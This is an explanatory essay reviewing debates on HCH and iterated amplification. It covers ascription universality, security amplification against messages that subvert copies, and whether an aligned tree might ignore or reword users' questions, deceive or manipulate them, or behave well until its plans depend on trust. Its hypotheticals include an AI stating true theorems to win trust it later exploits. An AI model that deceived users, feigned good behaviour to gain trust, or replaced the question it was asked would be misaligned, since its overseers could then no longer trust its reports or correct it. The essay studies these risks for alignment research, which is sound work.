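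Hubinger's corrected results are as follows:

| Class | Problems in it | Simplest scheme shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time | Imitating H without any help |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time | Weak HCH |
| NEXP | A program can check a proposed solution in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
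| R | Some program always solves them eventually | Strong HCH |

These are lower bounds, so a scheme could turn out to be more powerful than the table shows. But none of this power is evidence of safety. In every proof for HCH, the copies follow a program's rules without considering its purpose, and they would follow them the same way if that purpose were fraud. The answers are right because each problem has a definite right answer and the copies have a program that is certain to find it, but nobody has such a program for a question like "What should we do about the climate?"

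The results are also limited evidence of ability, because they show that a good strategy exists but don't show that H would think of it. One commenter pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy problem in this sense, since a program can simply contain the proof, though it took mathematicians centuries to find one. Another noted that he can solve small puzzles of a type classed as hard in complexity theory, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is classed as easy. He also found the proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because he doesn't expect any of these schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. Hubinger himself suggests treating the results as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the schemes are in theory.

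If anything, the proofs help Yudkowsky. They get HCH's enormous power from exactly the kind of blind work that he warned about.

### Banning programs that nobody understands

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that he had never relied on the idea that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned only if something in it pushes towards a bad result, such as a search that rewards answers for looking good. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could together build a harmful optimizer, and that they would then be "back to square one".

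Christiano's reply has some force. If a thousand copies of H each summarise a chapter of a history book and another copy combines the summaries, the result may be wrong or dull, but it is hard to see where a hidden aim would come from. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the copies' good intentions can't guarantee a good result, but Christiano replies that something must still cause a bad one, and that H can learn to leave out the causes.

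One cause to leave out is running arbitrary programs, which Hubinger would forbid in H's instructions. The ban can't cover every program, because a copy of H who adds a column of figures using the method she learned at school is also running a program. Presumably it covers programs that nobody in the tree understands. The copy who starts a program would have to enforce the ban, since a copy who receives only one step can't tell whether it belongs to a sorting routine or an AI.

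With the ban in place, Hubinger's proofs no longer establish how capable HCH is, because they depend on copies who will run any program they are given. A commenter doubted that HCH could do complex tasks without arbitrary programs if, for security, each copy only saw very short messages. Hubinger, who was already sceptical of such short messages, took this as a doubt about HCH's ability, not its alignment. Faced with the dilemma, he chooses to limit HCH to what the copies understand and accepts the loss of ability.

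Another commenter thought that H would need a similar ban on searching through every possible text for the one that wins the most approval. Working out such bans while keeping HCH highly capable might take a lot more alignment research. The commenter also worried that many problems can't be solved without that kind of search. For example, HCH may need it to find better ways of dividing up problems than people already use.

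### Two innocent questions

Christiano gives an example of a harmful optimizer that Hubinger's ban wouldn't rule out. A copy who wants to help the user asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. She then asks another copy, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions are reasonable, but together they can produce behaviour that is no longer corrigible.

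Suppose the user has asked for help with her savings. One copy studies her messages and reports that she wants as much money as possible when she retires in 20 years, without taking big risks. The next copy sees only this description. It reasons, correctly, that people lose a lot of money by selling in a panic when prices fall, and suggests changing the password on the account so that she can't sell. This is good advice by the standard the copy was given, and nobody in the tree meant her harm or ran a program they didn't understand. But the user would be horrified, because she also wants to be able to change her mind, which she never thought to mention.

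The trouble comes from turning an incomplete description into a target. H could learn to avoid this by passing on a warning with the description, such as "She must stay in control, so ask her before doing anything she can't undo." But the copies below must repeat the warning whenever they rephrase or divide the question. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaving it out, a chain of ten copies will keep it about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 about 37%.

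Christiano similarly concludes that H has to know which kinds of optimization make a group incorrigible and take care not to trigger them, and that being sensible isn't enough. He thought it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could do this today, but he expected it to go well only because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory. His answer to Yudkowsky is therefore a plan for research, and it gives little reason to trust an HCH built from people who don't yet have that theory.

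### Whether a tree can try to do anything

The example also raises a problem about what it means for HCH to be aligned. Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what H wants, which separates the AI's motivation from its competence. A critic asked how this definition applies to a system with more than one agent. He imagined a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person, with access to a superintelligent oracle. The imitation isn't careful enough, asks a question that sets off a dangerous optimization inside the oracle, and destroys the world. It is unclear whether this is a failure of motivation or of competence.

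Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation didn't want the world destroyed and didn't see it coming. The critic replied that once the oracle had started its dangerous work, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah then said that he wouldn't apply the distinction between competence and motivation to a system of several agents, because it doesn't really have a single motivation. The critic pointed out that HCH is also a person consulting a very capable oracle. If the distinction doesn't apply to such systems, it doesn't apply to HCH, which iterated amplification is supposed to approach.

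Christiano disagreed with Shah's restriction. He thought that "trying" makes as much sense for many agents as for one, as long as they form a coherent system, meaning one whose parts have settled on a common aim. An incoherent system may be trying to do several things at once. He suggested calling such a system aligned with H if everything it is trying to do is what H wants. On this definition, the person with the oracle is misaligned in any situation where they would ask a dangerous question. Shah came to roughly the same view. He added that HCH might be one of the few coherent systems of many agents, though he wasn't sure he believed it.

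In the critic's counterexample, a version of Christiano's two questions, the top copy asks for a good approximation of the user's values and then for the action that best satisfies it, so part of the tree is pursuing something the user doesn't want. Copies further down may also pursue conflicting goals.

On Christiano's definition, then, whether HCH is aligned can depend on the question. The tree might be aligned when asked about multiplication and misaligned when asked about savings. Calling HCH aligned without qualification is a claim about every question it might receive and every way the copies might divide those questions. Good behaviour on familiar questions is therefore less reassuring, because people will mostly want to use HCH on unfamiliar ones.

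### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposed a candidate for the premise that Yudkowsky found missing. The danger in a Chinese Room Bureaucracy is that the whole uses knowledge that none of the people can access. If the people could always get any knowledge the whole uses just by asking, their good intentions could influence how it is used. Ascription universality is an attempt to define this property precisely.

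We can learn what HCH believes by asking it. Other computations don't answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of reading beliefs into them. If a program makes a strong chess move, we can suppose it is trying to win and infer that it "believes" the move is good. We could also suppose it is trying to play like a human and infer beliefs about how humans play. HCH has to be at least as well informed as the program under all of these readings.

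"At least as well informed" can't mean that HCH's estimate is closer to the truth every time, because anyone can make a lucky guess. Christiano defines it from the point of view of an observer instead. Let 𝔼¹[X] be HCH's estimate of some quantity X, let 𝔼²[X] be the estimate that we read into the program, and let 𝔼 stand for the observer's own expectations. HCH dominates the program if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

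for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is any piece of information about the two sets of estimates, and "nice" means roughly that it is simple to state and that a limited number of the estimates, known to limited precision, are enough to confirm it. In words, whatever the observer learns about what HCH and the program think, the observer's best guess about X is the same as their best guess about HCH's estimate of X.

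For example, let X be 1 if a bridge will collapse and 0 if it won't. Suppose HCH's estimate of the chance of collapse is 20%, while the beliefs we read into the program imply 90%. The equation holds if you learn both numbers and settle on 20%, because you are then treating HCH's estimate as already including all the information behind the program's. It fails if you move to 50%, because you must then think the program's estimate reflects something HCH missed.

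No fixed system can dominate every program, since there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore gives HCH a budget that depends on the program. He hopes that, for some constant k greater than one, HCH with a budget of kn can dominate anything that runs on a budget of n. HCH is ascription universal if it does this for every program.

This would do a lot to answer Yudkowsky. Suppose the copies run a program they don't understand, and it designs a computer with a working backdoor for an attacker. A universal HCH with a somewhat larger budget will know about the backdoor, and a copy can ask before anyone builds the computer. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal.

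A copy still has to think of asking, and in the savings example nobody saw a reason to. The definition also depends on who the observer is. From your point of view, HCH fails the test if it doesn't know what you had for breakfast, because you would trust your own memory over its estimate. Christiano regards this as a flaw in the definition and hopes someone will find a better one. He thinks it may be enough for safety that we don't expect the program to trick HCH, even if we can't be certain it won't. His reason is that people worry about AI because they have grounds to expect harm.

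He also doubts that the simplest form of HCH is universal. If the copies can read messages of any length and complexity, some messages are likely to make them behave badly. Restricting them to simple messages removes skills that need longer ones, as in the translation example, so HCH then knows less than we do by our own standards. He hopes that some intermediate set of messages is narrow enough to be safe but still rich enough to make HCH universal.

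### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

The hardest programs to dominate are those that work well for reasons nobody can explain. Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses a human example, Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century who recorded nearly 3,900 results. Many came to him suddenly, and he credited his family's goddess for them. Others have since proved nearly all of his results correct.

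In one story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, an endless nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When asked how he had done it, he said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and the answer had come to him.

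HCH could solve the original puzzle without any insight of this kind. A copy who knows some algebra can show that the two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Other copies can then try all 451 values of n, and one will find that n = 288 gives x = 204. Any copy can check this, since 204² and 288 × 289/2 are both 41,616. The general solution is harder to find. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)) gets closer to the square root of 2 with each step, and one of the steps is 577/408, where the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. Another step, 99/70, gives n = 49 and x = 35. Copies can prove that this fraction works, but only after somebody has suggested it.

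Zhu thinks that dividing reasoning into explicit steps is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but he doubts that it can reproduce the intuitions behind them, because he knows of no mathematician since who has thought the same way. To dominate an AI that proves theorems in Ramanujan's style, HCH would need to be as well informed as the AI about claims that nobody has proved yet, and Zhu sees no reason to think that it would be.

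A participant in a related discussion answered that HCH may rely on an intuition because it works. If thousands of the AI's claims have turned out to be true, copies can give its next claim a high probability without knowing where it came from. Ramanujan's colleagues could have treated his claims the same way. This makes Zhu's requirement less demanding, because HCH only has to know how far to trust Ramanujan and doesn't have to think like him.

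The same participant pointed out that this fails if the AI is stating true theorems only to win trust that it plans to exploit later. One hypothesis is that the AI's claims are always true, and another is that they are true only when someone can check them. Both predict a perfect record on checkable claims, so even 3,900 successes don't change the odds between them. If you start out thinking they are equally likely, you will still think so at the end, and a critic objected that a near-50% chance of deception doesn't seem safe. Only knowledge of what is going on inside the AI could help, and ascription universality is supposed to cover programs like this one, which doesn't reveal its reasons.

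HCH could get this knowledge by analyzing the AI's program to work out why it succeeds. A commenter on Zhu's post thought this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. Understanding the program might require new theories, and the effort could grow much faster than the size of the program. If the number of steps needed to understand a program is the square of the number needed to run it, a million-step program takes a million times as many steps to understand as to run, and a billion-step program takes a billion times as many, so no constant k would be large enough for every program. An unlimited HCH could do the work for any program, provided that the copies were able to develop the theories.

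### Later work on universality

Christiano presented the definition as preliminary and expected others to replace it. A researcher who later wrote a guide to the idea, with Christiano's feedback, complained that hardly anyone had discussed it. In the guide, the researcher treats universality as an open problem and suggests that Christiano's formula matters less than what it would take to understand everything useful about a computation. Nobody has proved that HCH is ascription universal, and there is no precise statement to prove yet because "reasonable way of reading beliefs" has no exact definition.

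Christiano also suggested a use for the property, and a participant in a research training programme developed that idea further under Hubinger's guidance. A "filter" made from a second HCH examines the work of the first. One part looks for the most useful way to check whether a proposal is a problem, and another carries out the check. In the participant's parable, an HCH that has improved social welfare for years proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because blue skin scores extremely well on all of its measures. A human board that trusts the system approves the plan. A filter would consult medical records and even poetry, notice how people feel about changes to their bodies, and object. But the filter can be relied on to catch such problems only if it dominates the HCH it checks, and the participant admitted that it barely exists yet. A commenter asked what it would add to telling the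 human overseers to be careful.

A commenter on Zhu's post suggested a filter that doesn't need full universality. It would reject any computation that HCH can't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own budget. That would stop the copies from acting on a program whose aims they couldn't work out, but they would also have to reject an AI like Ramanujan, no matter how often its claims had turned out to be true.

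## Whether bad ideas could take over the tree

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if every copy keeps trying to help, but a copy might also read something that makes him stop trying. Any message that does this is an attack, even if nobody intended it. Every node in HCH is a copy of H with the same weaknesses, so a misleading argument that works on one node will work on every node that meets it in similar circumstances.

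Christiano distinguishes attacks from random lapses. He imagines that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. In cousin_it's tree, where 1.1 billion copies each work for a day, about 1,100 of them would feel that urge. Voting can deal with this: if three copies do each job and the majority decides, a failure rate of ε per copy becomes 3ε² − 2ε³ for the group. When ε is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion, and the chance that even one group in the whole tree fails is about 0.3%. Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification. His own scheme is subtler than a majority vote, and he thinks the problem is probably solvable.

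As with the votes on Towers of Hanoi moves, the formula assumes that failures are independent. If an argument persuades H to sabotage the work nine times out of ten, three copies who have all read it will produce a bad majority 97% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Christiano therefore treats attacks as a separate problem, security amplification: combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

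### Which messages reach the top

Wentworth thinks a large tree could produce attacks that nobody designed, even if no copy has bad intentions. A copy near the bottom might ignore his question, reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and give an argument. If the copy above finds the argument compelling, he passes it on. In an enormous tree, many copies will send messages like this, and the copies in the middle have to choose between them. The messages that reach the top will be the ones, out of a vast number, that copies most like to pass on, whether or not they are true.

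Mild preferences about what to pass on compound over many levels. In a tree of ten levels, a message from the bottom has to get past eight people before the top copy sees it. Suppose each of them passes on a gripping falsehood 90% of the time and a dull but important truth 50% of the time. The falsehood gets through 43% of the time and the truth 0.4% of the time. Even with 100 such truths at the bottom for every falsehood, the top copy would hear slightly more falsehoods than truths.

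Wentworth adds that people reflexively hold back evidence against their own answers and avoid tests that might prove them wrong, even in groups where hardly anyone seeks credit. A claim is more convincing without its counterevidence, so it spreads further. In a company, a rumour may reach someone who has no patience for that sort of rumour. HCH lacks this safeguard because every reader is a copy of the same person, and a message that appealed to one copy will probably appeal to the next.

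H could discard any reply that doesn't answer the question he asked, but he would then lose real warnings. A copy calculating the load on one span of a bridge may notice that the drawings show the wrong river. It would be better for H to ask a new copy whether the claim is true, without passing on the argument for it. The answer to "Do these drawings show the right river?" doesn't depend on how alarming the original message was. This works for claims that a copy can check, but less well for a claim like "It would be wrong to help with this project", which the new copy would have to judge mostly by more arguments.

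Nobody knows how strong this selection would be. Shah agreed that it could become a major problem, but didn't think there was great real-world evidence that selection alone makes teams not worth having. Wentworth thinks this kind of selection already does significant damage to our civilisation. But messages in a society can spread in any direction, while a copy in weak HCH hears only from the copy who asked him the question and the copies he consults.

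### Patterns that repair themselves

David Udell, a philosophy PhD student, wrote a paper on questions that might turn a copy against the rest of the tree. He compared them to adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a machine learning model. For instance, a small shift in an X-ray's colours might make a model miss a tumour. Evolution didn't make human brains secure, so Udell thought it plausible that some 280-character strings could rewire a reader's goals, much as certain flashing lights cause seizures.

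A commenter who had also written an essay on HCH found the comparison misleading. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eradicate, but they probably won't come up unless a powerful adversary is searching for them. The commenter was more interested in patterns that people fall into without any help and that survive careless copying. A text that works like a flashing light will probably stop working if someone rewords it. Sadness is more robust, because a copy who reads a very sad message and summarises it badly is still likely to write something sad, and the next reader will add some sadness of his own. Udell agreed that adversarial examples matter less as long as nothing inside HCH acts as an adversary.

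By this reasoning, cousin_it's brainwashing answer is less worrying than ordinary habits of mind, because every copy would have to reproduce the brainwashing text exactly. The commenter's essay lists more likely patterns, including an apparent solution to the entire problem that seems too important not to share, a joke so funny that people pass it on against their better judgment, and a seductive conspiracy theory. The most ordinary is a way of framing the problem. For example, a copy who asks how to make a drug cheaper will get answers about cost, and he and the copies below him may not think to ask whether the drug works.

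A pattern passed down the tree has to end when the questions do, but one passed back up lasts for as long as each copy who receives it tends to reproduce it. If the pattern survives each level with probability r, it disappears after 1/(1 − r) levels on average, which is ten levels when r is 0.9. It may never disappear if repetition makes it less likely to be lost. For example, if the chance of losing it at successive levels is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has a 50% chance of lasting forever.

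Good patterns could last too, since well-thought-out answers encourage more such answers. But good reasoning about vaccines looks different from good reasoning about ethics, and the essay gives no reason to expect one pattern that covers both. Its discussion of philosophy is the most pessimistic. H may be in an unproductive frame of mind when he is copied, and every node then starts in it. If the top copy asks for any argument that might change his mind, he will mostly get the arguments that spread best, which may not be the best ones.

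One reader replied that human researchers also pass ideas from one day to the next, so if these patterns doom HCH, they should also doom our own attempts at the same problems. The reader suggested that HCH could imitate ordinary research. H receives the question "What are the most useful thoughts I can come up with in n rounds?" If n is one, he thinks on his own. Otherwise he asks the same question with n − 1 rounds, studies the reply and spends his remaining time improving it.

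The essay's author accepted that ordinary life has such patterns too, but replied that HCH is a psychological "monoculture" and that a message carries far less information than a person remembers from the day before. A monoculture should make the patterns easier to fall into, longer-lasting and stranger. In response, the reader suggested putting many people in the tree, perhaps everyone who works on the risks of AI, but not the whole world, because that might also let in a hostile AI.

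### Making the simplest attack more complex

Christiano argues that a tree can be more secure than its members. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and let k⁰ be the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to divide. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the tree can keep splitting a dangerous question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group of copies is then more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds no attack should remain at any complexity that could come up in practice.

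To measure complexity, Christiano imagines H picking a question at random by any method that isn't actively evil. H might type random letters, or think of an event in his life and ask about that. Half the time, he picks a random question, imagines answering it, and then picks one of the subquestions that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

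k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that H would produce one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

A subquestion Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to Q′, and let each of them have N subquestions. H uses the subquestion method half the time, and once he has started from one of these questions he has a one in N chance of picking Q′. He can also come up with Q′ in other ways, so

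µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + ...) / 2N.

The right-hand side is at least as large as µ(Q) if Q makes up at most 1/(2N) of the sum. In other words, splitting is sure to simplify a question if someone who saw only the subquestion would be unlikely to guess which question it came from. For example, a copy who has to find the date of a strike can't tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

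If each question has 16 subquestions, Q can make up at most 1/32 of the sum. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about the question it came from. If 64 questions lead to Q′, each with a complexity of 40 bits, the sum is 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so Q′ has a complexity below 39 bits. If only eight such questions led to Q′, the limit would be 42 bits, so Q′ might be no simpler than the questions that led to it.

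The argument needs five things, and Christiano supports some of them much better than others:

| What the argument needs | Christiano's support for it |
|---|---|
| A way to split a question without any copy reading all of it | He proposed one that uses pointers, but later wrote that it can't work on its own |
| A suitable measure of complexity | He offers k(Q), but says there is "no way" it is the right definition |
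| Questions above k⁰ split into simpler ones | He gives the inequality, which applies if each subquestion discards enough information |
| Questions below k⁰ are safe | He relies mostly on intuition, though developers could check by mass testing |
| A group of cooperative copies is cooperative | He calls this an important open question |

The inequality describes a good division but doesn't show that H can find one. Christiano's intuition about safe questions also leaves little margin. He would feel pretty safe relying on 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack, and pretty unsafe relying on 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). The "impoverished overseer" from the translation example handles the billion most common questions, or about 30 bits, which is already slightly more than he felt safe about.

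This measure is also better at excluding strange attacks than familiar ones. Because µ reflects what H would naturally ask, gibberish that changes his goals counts as very complex, while a tempting way of framing a problem counts as simple. Self-repairing patterns could therefore survive any amount of splitting. The inequality also concerns questions passed down the tree, whereas Wentworth's urgent messages are replies passed up it.

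Christiano tried out his proposal on imaginary weaknesses, including one where H fails whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". With pointers, one copy of H could see the word "playing" and another "solitaire", while the copies above them worked with descriptions such as "a statement that someone isn't doing a certain activity". Together, the copies could understand the phrase without any of them reading it. If even thinking of the phrase made H fail, the copies could choose their words partly at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to steer them towards it.

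Splitting up words doesn't protect against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because someone has to judge the argument. A copy might instead judge a description of it, for instance by deciding how to check whether a conclusion follows from two premises without reading any of the three. An argument that relied on rhetoric should stop convincing H once he looks at the steps that persuaded him. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces H, still convinces him when he reads a description of how it did so, and so on at every further stage, so no number of rounds would stop it. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like this, and wasn't sure that it would count as an attack if H endorsed the reasoning at every stage. However, a mistaken belief shared by all the copies could have this effect.

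He also considered gut reactions that H can't break down. For example, H might panic at a thought experiment about torture and give an irrational answer. He hoped that changing the surrounding argument would make H less dependent on any one reaction. He again presented the proposal as plausible but in need of testing with people.

### What the defences cost

Udell thinks developers can keep attacks under control by combining several defences. He reports a general reason for optimism from Christiano, who expects people designing defences on purpose to use resources more efficiently than dangers that arise by accident, and to keep that advantage as the tree grows. This argument is fairly convincing for strange texts that nobody is looking for, but less so for Wentworth's messages, because a bigger tree also provides more messages for selection to act on.

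One defence is to keep messages short. Christiano estimates that the longest message guaranteed to be safe is about six common words. A copy who has turned against the task could hardly fit a persuasive argument into that. But HCH also loses skills that need longer messages, as it did with translation. A commenter on Udell's paper also pointed out that the opening message only has to make the copy above ask for more. A six-word message such as "There is something you must know" could do that.

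Developers could also give H a list of questions to refuse. Udell suggests that H might say he can't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice, including how to respond to threats). In Udell's example, a copy of H runs a program that searches for proofs, and the program returns a valid proof that many simulated versions of him will be tortured unless he follows its suggestion. Even a level-headed person who had been warned about such threats might give in.

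Wei Dai objected that an HCH with these rules couldn't help with moral and social progress, or with decisions that an opponent forces on us. Udell accepted that it couldn't help with politics. He considers people hopeless at reasoning about politics and would leave it to a later, more powerful AI that HCH had helped to design. He was more worried about decision theory, because researchers may need it to finish solving alignment, and he called his own answer inadequate. A list of forbidden questions also protects HCH only while H wants to follow it, and the arguments it is meant to keep out include those that could convince him to make an exception.

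Udell also suggests having extra copies read the records of each node's work and remove any node that has turned against the task. An ideal HCH has no limit on extra copies. But a checker who reads the argument that misled the first copy may be misled too, so he would have to judge the node's behaviour without seeing the argument.

Choosing H carefully should help against crude propaganda, especially if H takes the work seriously and knows what to watch for. Wentworth thinks a society of his own copies might cope with selection among messages, because it is the kind of thing they would look out for. He isn't confident of this, and he is much more pessimistic about societies made of copies of the vast majority of other people. He also distrusts his own optimism, because he expects that most people believe a society of their copies would do better than existing societies, and that most of them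 are wrong.

H can also be a team, which brings back some of the variety that copying removes. One participant suggested a team of Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wei Dai, and pointed out that different levels of the tree could have different teams. If a bad argument has an independent 10% chance of convincing each of four people, it has a 0.01% chance of convincing all of them. But if a large tree produced a million bad arguments, about 100 would still convince all four. The real number would probably be higher, because team members share a culture and persuade one another. A team that acts only when everyone agrees will also reject some good arguments.

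The same participant thought HCH was vulnerable to selection mainly because its copies rarely test their ideas against the world, and proposed putting H in a laboratory. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the copies could run experiments there. Without a laboratory, he expected his copies to spend a huge part of their time finding ways to keep their ideas grounded in reality, though they could still draw on everything people already know and run experiments on each other. A laboratory is most useful for testing claims about physics or medicine, and least useful for moral arguments and predictions about the distant future.

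Contact with the world also lets in messages from others. Wei Dai suggested that a hostile AI outside HCH might search for a message that looks innocent but leads a copy working on it to ask a question that turns other copies against the task. This could happen even if HCH never ran a dangerous search itself. Udell had assumed that no such adversary would have access to HCH. He took comfort from how few texts people have written that can overturn a careful reader's goals, but said that nobody could infer from this that computer searches would also find few. Developers could keep a hostile AI's messages out by cutting the tree off from the outside world, but then H would lose the experiments that made Wentworth more optimistic.

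## Whether HCH would answer the question it was asked

Even if no message turns a copy against the task, HCH might not do it. Udell wrote in his paper that HCH makes a serious effort at the problem it receives, returns an answer and stops, because a hard-working person would do the same. A commenter replied that this is true only when a large, competent group of people would make that effort, and that sometimes they wouldn't.

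In the commenter's deliberately contrived example, H knows that the output "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. The user asks, "What is the capital of France?" H would write "42", so a perfectly run HCH also returns "42", ignoring the question because it is aligned with H. The commenter had never seen an argument for calling an HCH aligned if it replied "Paris" and let the world end.

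The commenter calls a system task-aligned if it reliably works on the task it receives in the most aligned way it can. In the example, HCH can't be both aligned and task-aligned, and the same conflict comes up whenever H would prefer not to do the task. HCH takes in text and returns text, and H decides whether that text answers the question.

### A better question than the one asked

A milder version of the "42" case could be common, though nobody expects one as clear-cut. If answering the best question HCH can think of would do 1,000 times as much good as accurately answering the user's, an H who cares about the world has a reason to answer that question instead. The commenter thought HCH might have 100,000 more important questions to deal with before the user's, and reading those answers at one a minute, day and night, would take about ten weeks.

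Joe Collman made this argument about debate before a human judge in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" One debater, Alice, answers 4. The other, Bob, describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues that declaring him the winner would be best for the world. The judge is told to pick the best answer to the question, but a judge who cares mainly about consequences will pick Bob. Collman was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for debaters who play perfectly before such a judge. He was only about 70% confident that there was no easy fix and that developers couldn't safely ignore it.

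Two readers asked why Bob should win, since the judge has read both answers and can use Bob's plan while still marking Alice's answer correct. Collman replied that the verdict trains the debaters, so a win for Bob encourages them to volunteer vital information. He compared the debate to someone in a burning building asking when to have lunch. One debater says there's a fire, and the other says one o'clock. Collman thinks very few people would reward "one o'clock", and that we wouldn't want the values of those who would to have much influence.

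The argument is weaker for HCH, and Collman himself called the implications there less clear-cut. Running an ideal HCH doesn't train anything, so the top copy has no future behaviour to reward and only has to decide what to write. He can usually write both answers, since "Paris" takes up only half a percent of a 1,000-character limit. Bob also has every reason in debate to search for a distraction that will win, whereas nobody in HCH searches for one unless H asks, and an H who wants to know the capital of France probably won't ask anybody.

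But on harder questions, H might well ask a copy, "What does this user most need to know?" H can consult copies freely, so a conscientious H could make a habit of this. If the reply is important and the user's question needs a long answer, there may not be room for both. Collman expects a gradual change in which a system first clarifies questions, then adjusts and extends them, and finally ignores them. He thinks this could start soon after the system becomes better than its users at choosing what to ask next.

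H could also answer now and let the user ask the important question tomorrow. But Collman points out how much we might lose by waiting. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts two more stars out of our reach every second. He guesses that each second of delay in reducing the risk of extinction loses us another ten million stars on average, or 36 billion an hour. An H who accepted these figures would hardly ever answer ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Most people don't make decisions this way, though, and H also has a practical reason to answer. Users whose questions keep going unanswered will stop using HCH, and then H can't help with anything.

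Users could avoid the conflict by asking HCH which question to ask. The commenter noted that HCH would then supply both the questions and the answers, adding, "If there's a tool in this scenario, it's us." Shimi also saw a problem with HCH as a definition. Christiano offered it as a model of a person's enlightened judgment, and we expect enlightened judgment about a question to answer that question.

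### The same values with more resources

Udell argued that if developers choose H carefully, HCH will share H's goals and ours, and that if H wouldn't deliberately mislead us, HCH won't either. The commenter objected that copying a person preserves their values (what they ultimately care about) but not their goals, which depend on what they are able to do. Someone who wouldn't do a thing now might do it if they had a trillion dollars.

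For example, a nurse who cares about malaria might give £50 a month to a charity. With a trillion dollars and the same values, she might buy drug companies, pay for election campaigns, and hide her plans from a government that wanted to stop her. Similarly, an H who has never lied to a colleague may never have faced a situation where a lie would save a million people. The commenter thought HCH was unlikely to mislead users as an end in itself, but it might do so as a means to something else, for instance if its users were doing something terrible and there was too little time left to persuade them honestly.

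The comparison with money probably exaggerates the change. Copying H also preserves his habits, and many people are honest out of habit, without working out the consequences each time. The top copy has only a short time to abandon a lifelong habit. But we have only seen how people behave with ordinary resources, not with a billion assistants who could tell them what a particular lie would achieve.

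### When a strange answer stops being a warning

The commenter thinks an HCH that manipulated its users would not necessarily be misaligned, though most people would take the manipulation as proof that it was. People sometimes want others to deceive them. A man who is giving up smoking may ask his wife to hide his cigarettes and lie about where they are. An HCH that did what its users wanted would manipulate them in cases like this. If "aligned" instead means doing what users would want if they understood more, an aligned HCH would also manipulate them when they should want it to but don't.

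A reader of Collman's argument objected that if ignoring the question is the right decision, there is no problem, and if it's the wrong decision, a rational judge won't make it. Collman answered that real judges aren't fully rational, and that good decisions to ignore a question make bad ones harder to detect. If an aligned system sometimes ignores questions, an ignored question is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

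An evasive answer is much weaker evidence of misalignment if aligned systems sometimes avoid questions too. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a system is misaligned, and you expect a misaligned system to avoid 20% of your questions. If an aligned system would never avoid a question, a single evasive answer proves misalignment, but if it would avoid 10% of them, the same answer raises your estimate to only 9.5%.

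Good behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. If H has plans that depend on the user's trust, H has a reason to answer ordinary questions well until the plans matter. The commenter lists this, along with lying and refusing to answer, among the things an aligned HCH would do whenever H would do them. None of these behaviours would be harmful if HCH were certainly aligned with us, but developers would have to find out whether it is without some of the clearest signs.

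### A meek assistant

Udell replied that HCH doesn't need to know which questions matter most. He thought of it as a first-generation research assistant that would help people finish solving alignment. It could be "meek", meaning that it would work on whatever its users asked, even when their own values gave them reason to ask something else. They would then use it to design a second-generation system that could deal with badly chosen questions. Udell accepted that a meek assistant has problems too, since its users have to think very carefully about what they ask.

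The commenter had no objection to a meek assistant, but hadn't seen any argument that HCH would be one. Supporters say that HCH is aligned because it does what H would do. A meek version would have to behave differently from H in the cases where H wouldn't be meek. The supporters' reason for trusting HCH doesn't apply in those cases, and the commenter didn't know what other reason could replace it.

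Shah imagines each node as an AI system with roughly human ability that is only trying to do its task and lacks a person's other desires. When Wentworth asked why a system that mimics people would be so different from them, Shah said he considers training a system without those desires the hard part. Collman also thought his own argument might not apply to a tree of corrigible assistants like those Zhu describes, because the argument depends on human motives. Both suggestions replace the person in HCH, so developers could no longer rely on Yudkowsky's concession that an exact copy of a person is as aligned as the person. They would have to show separately that the assistant was corrigible.

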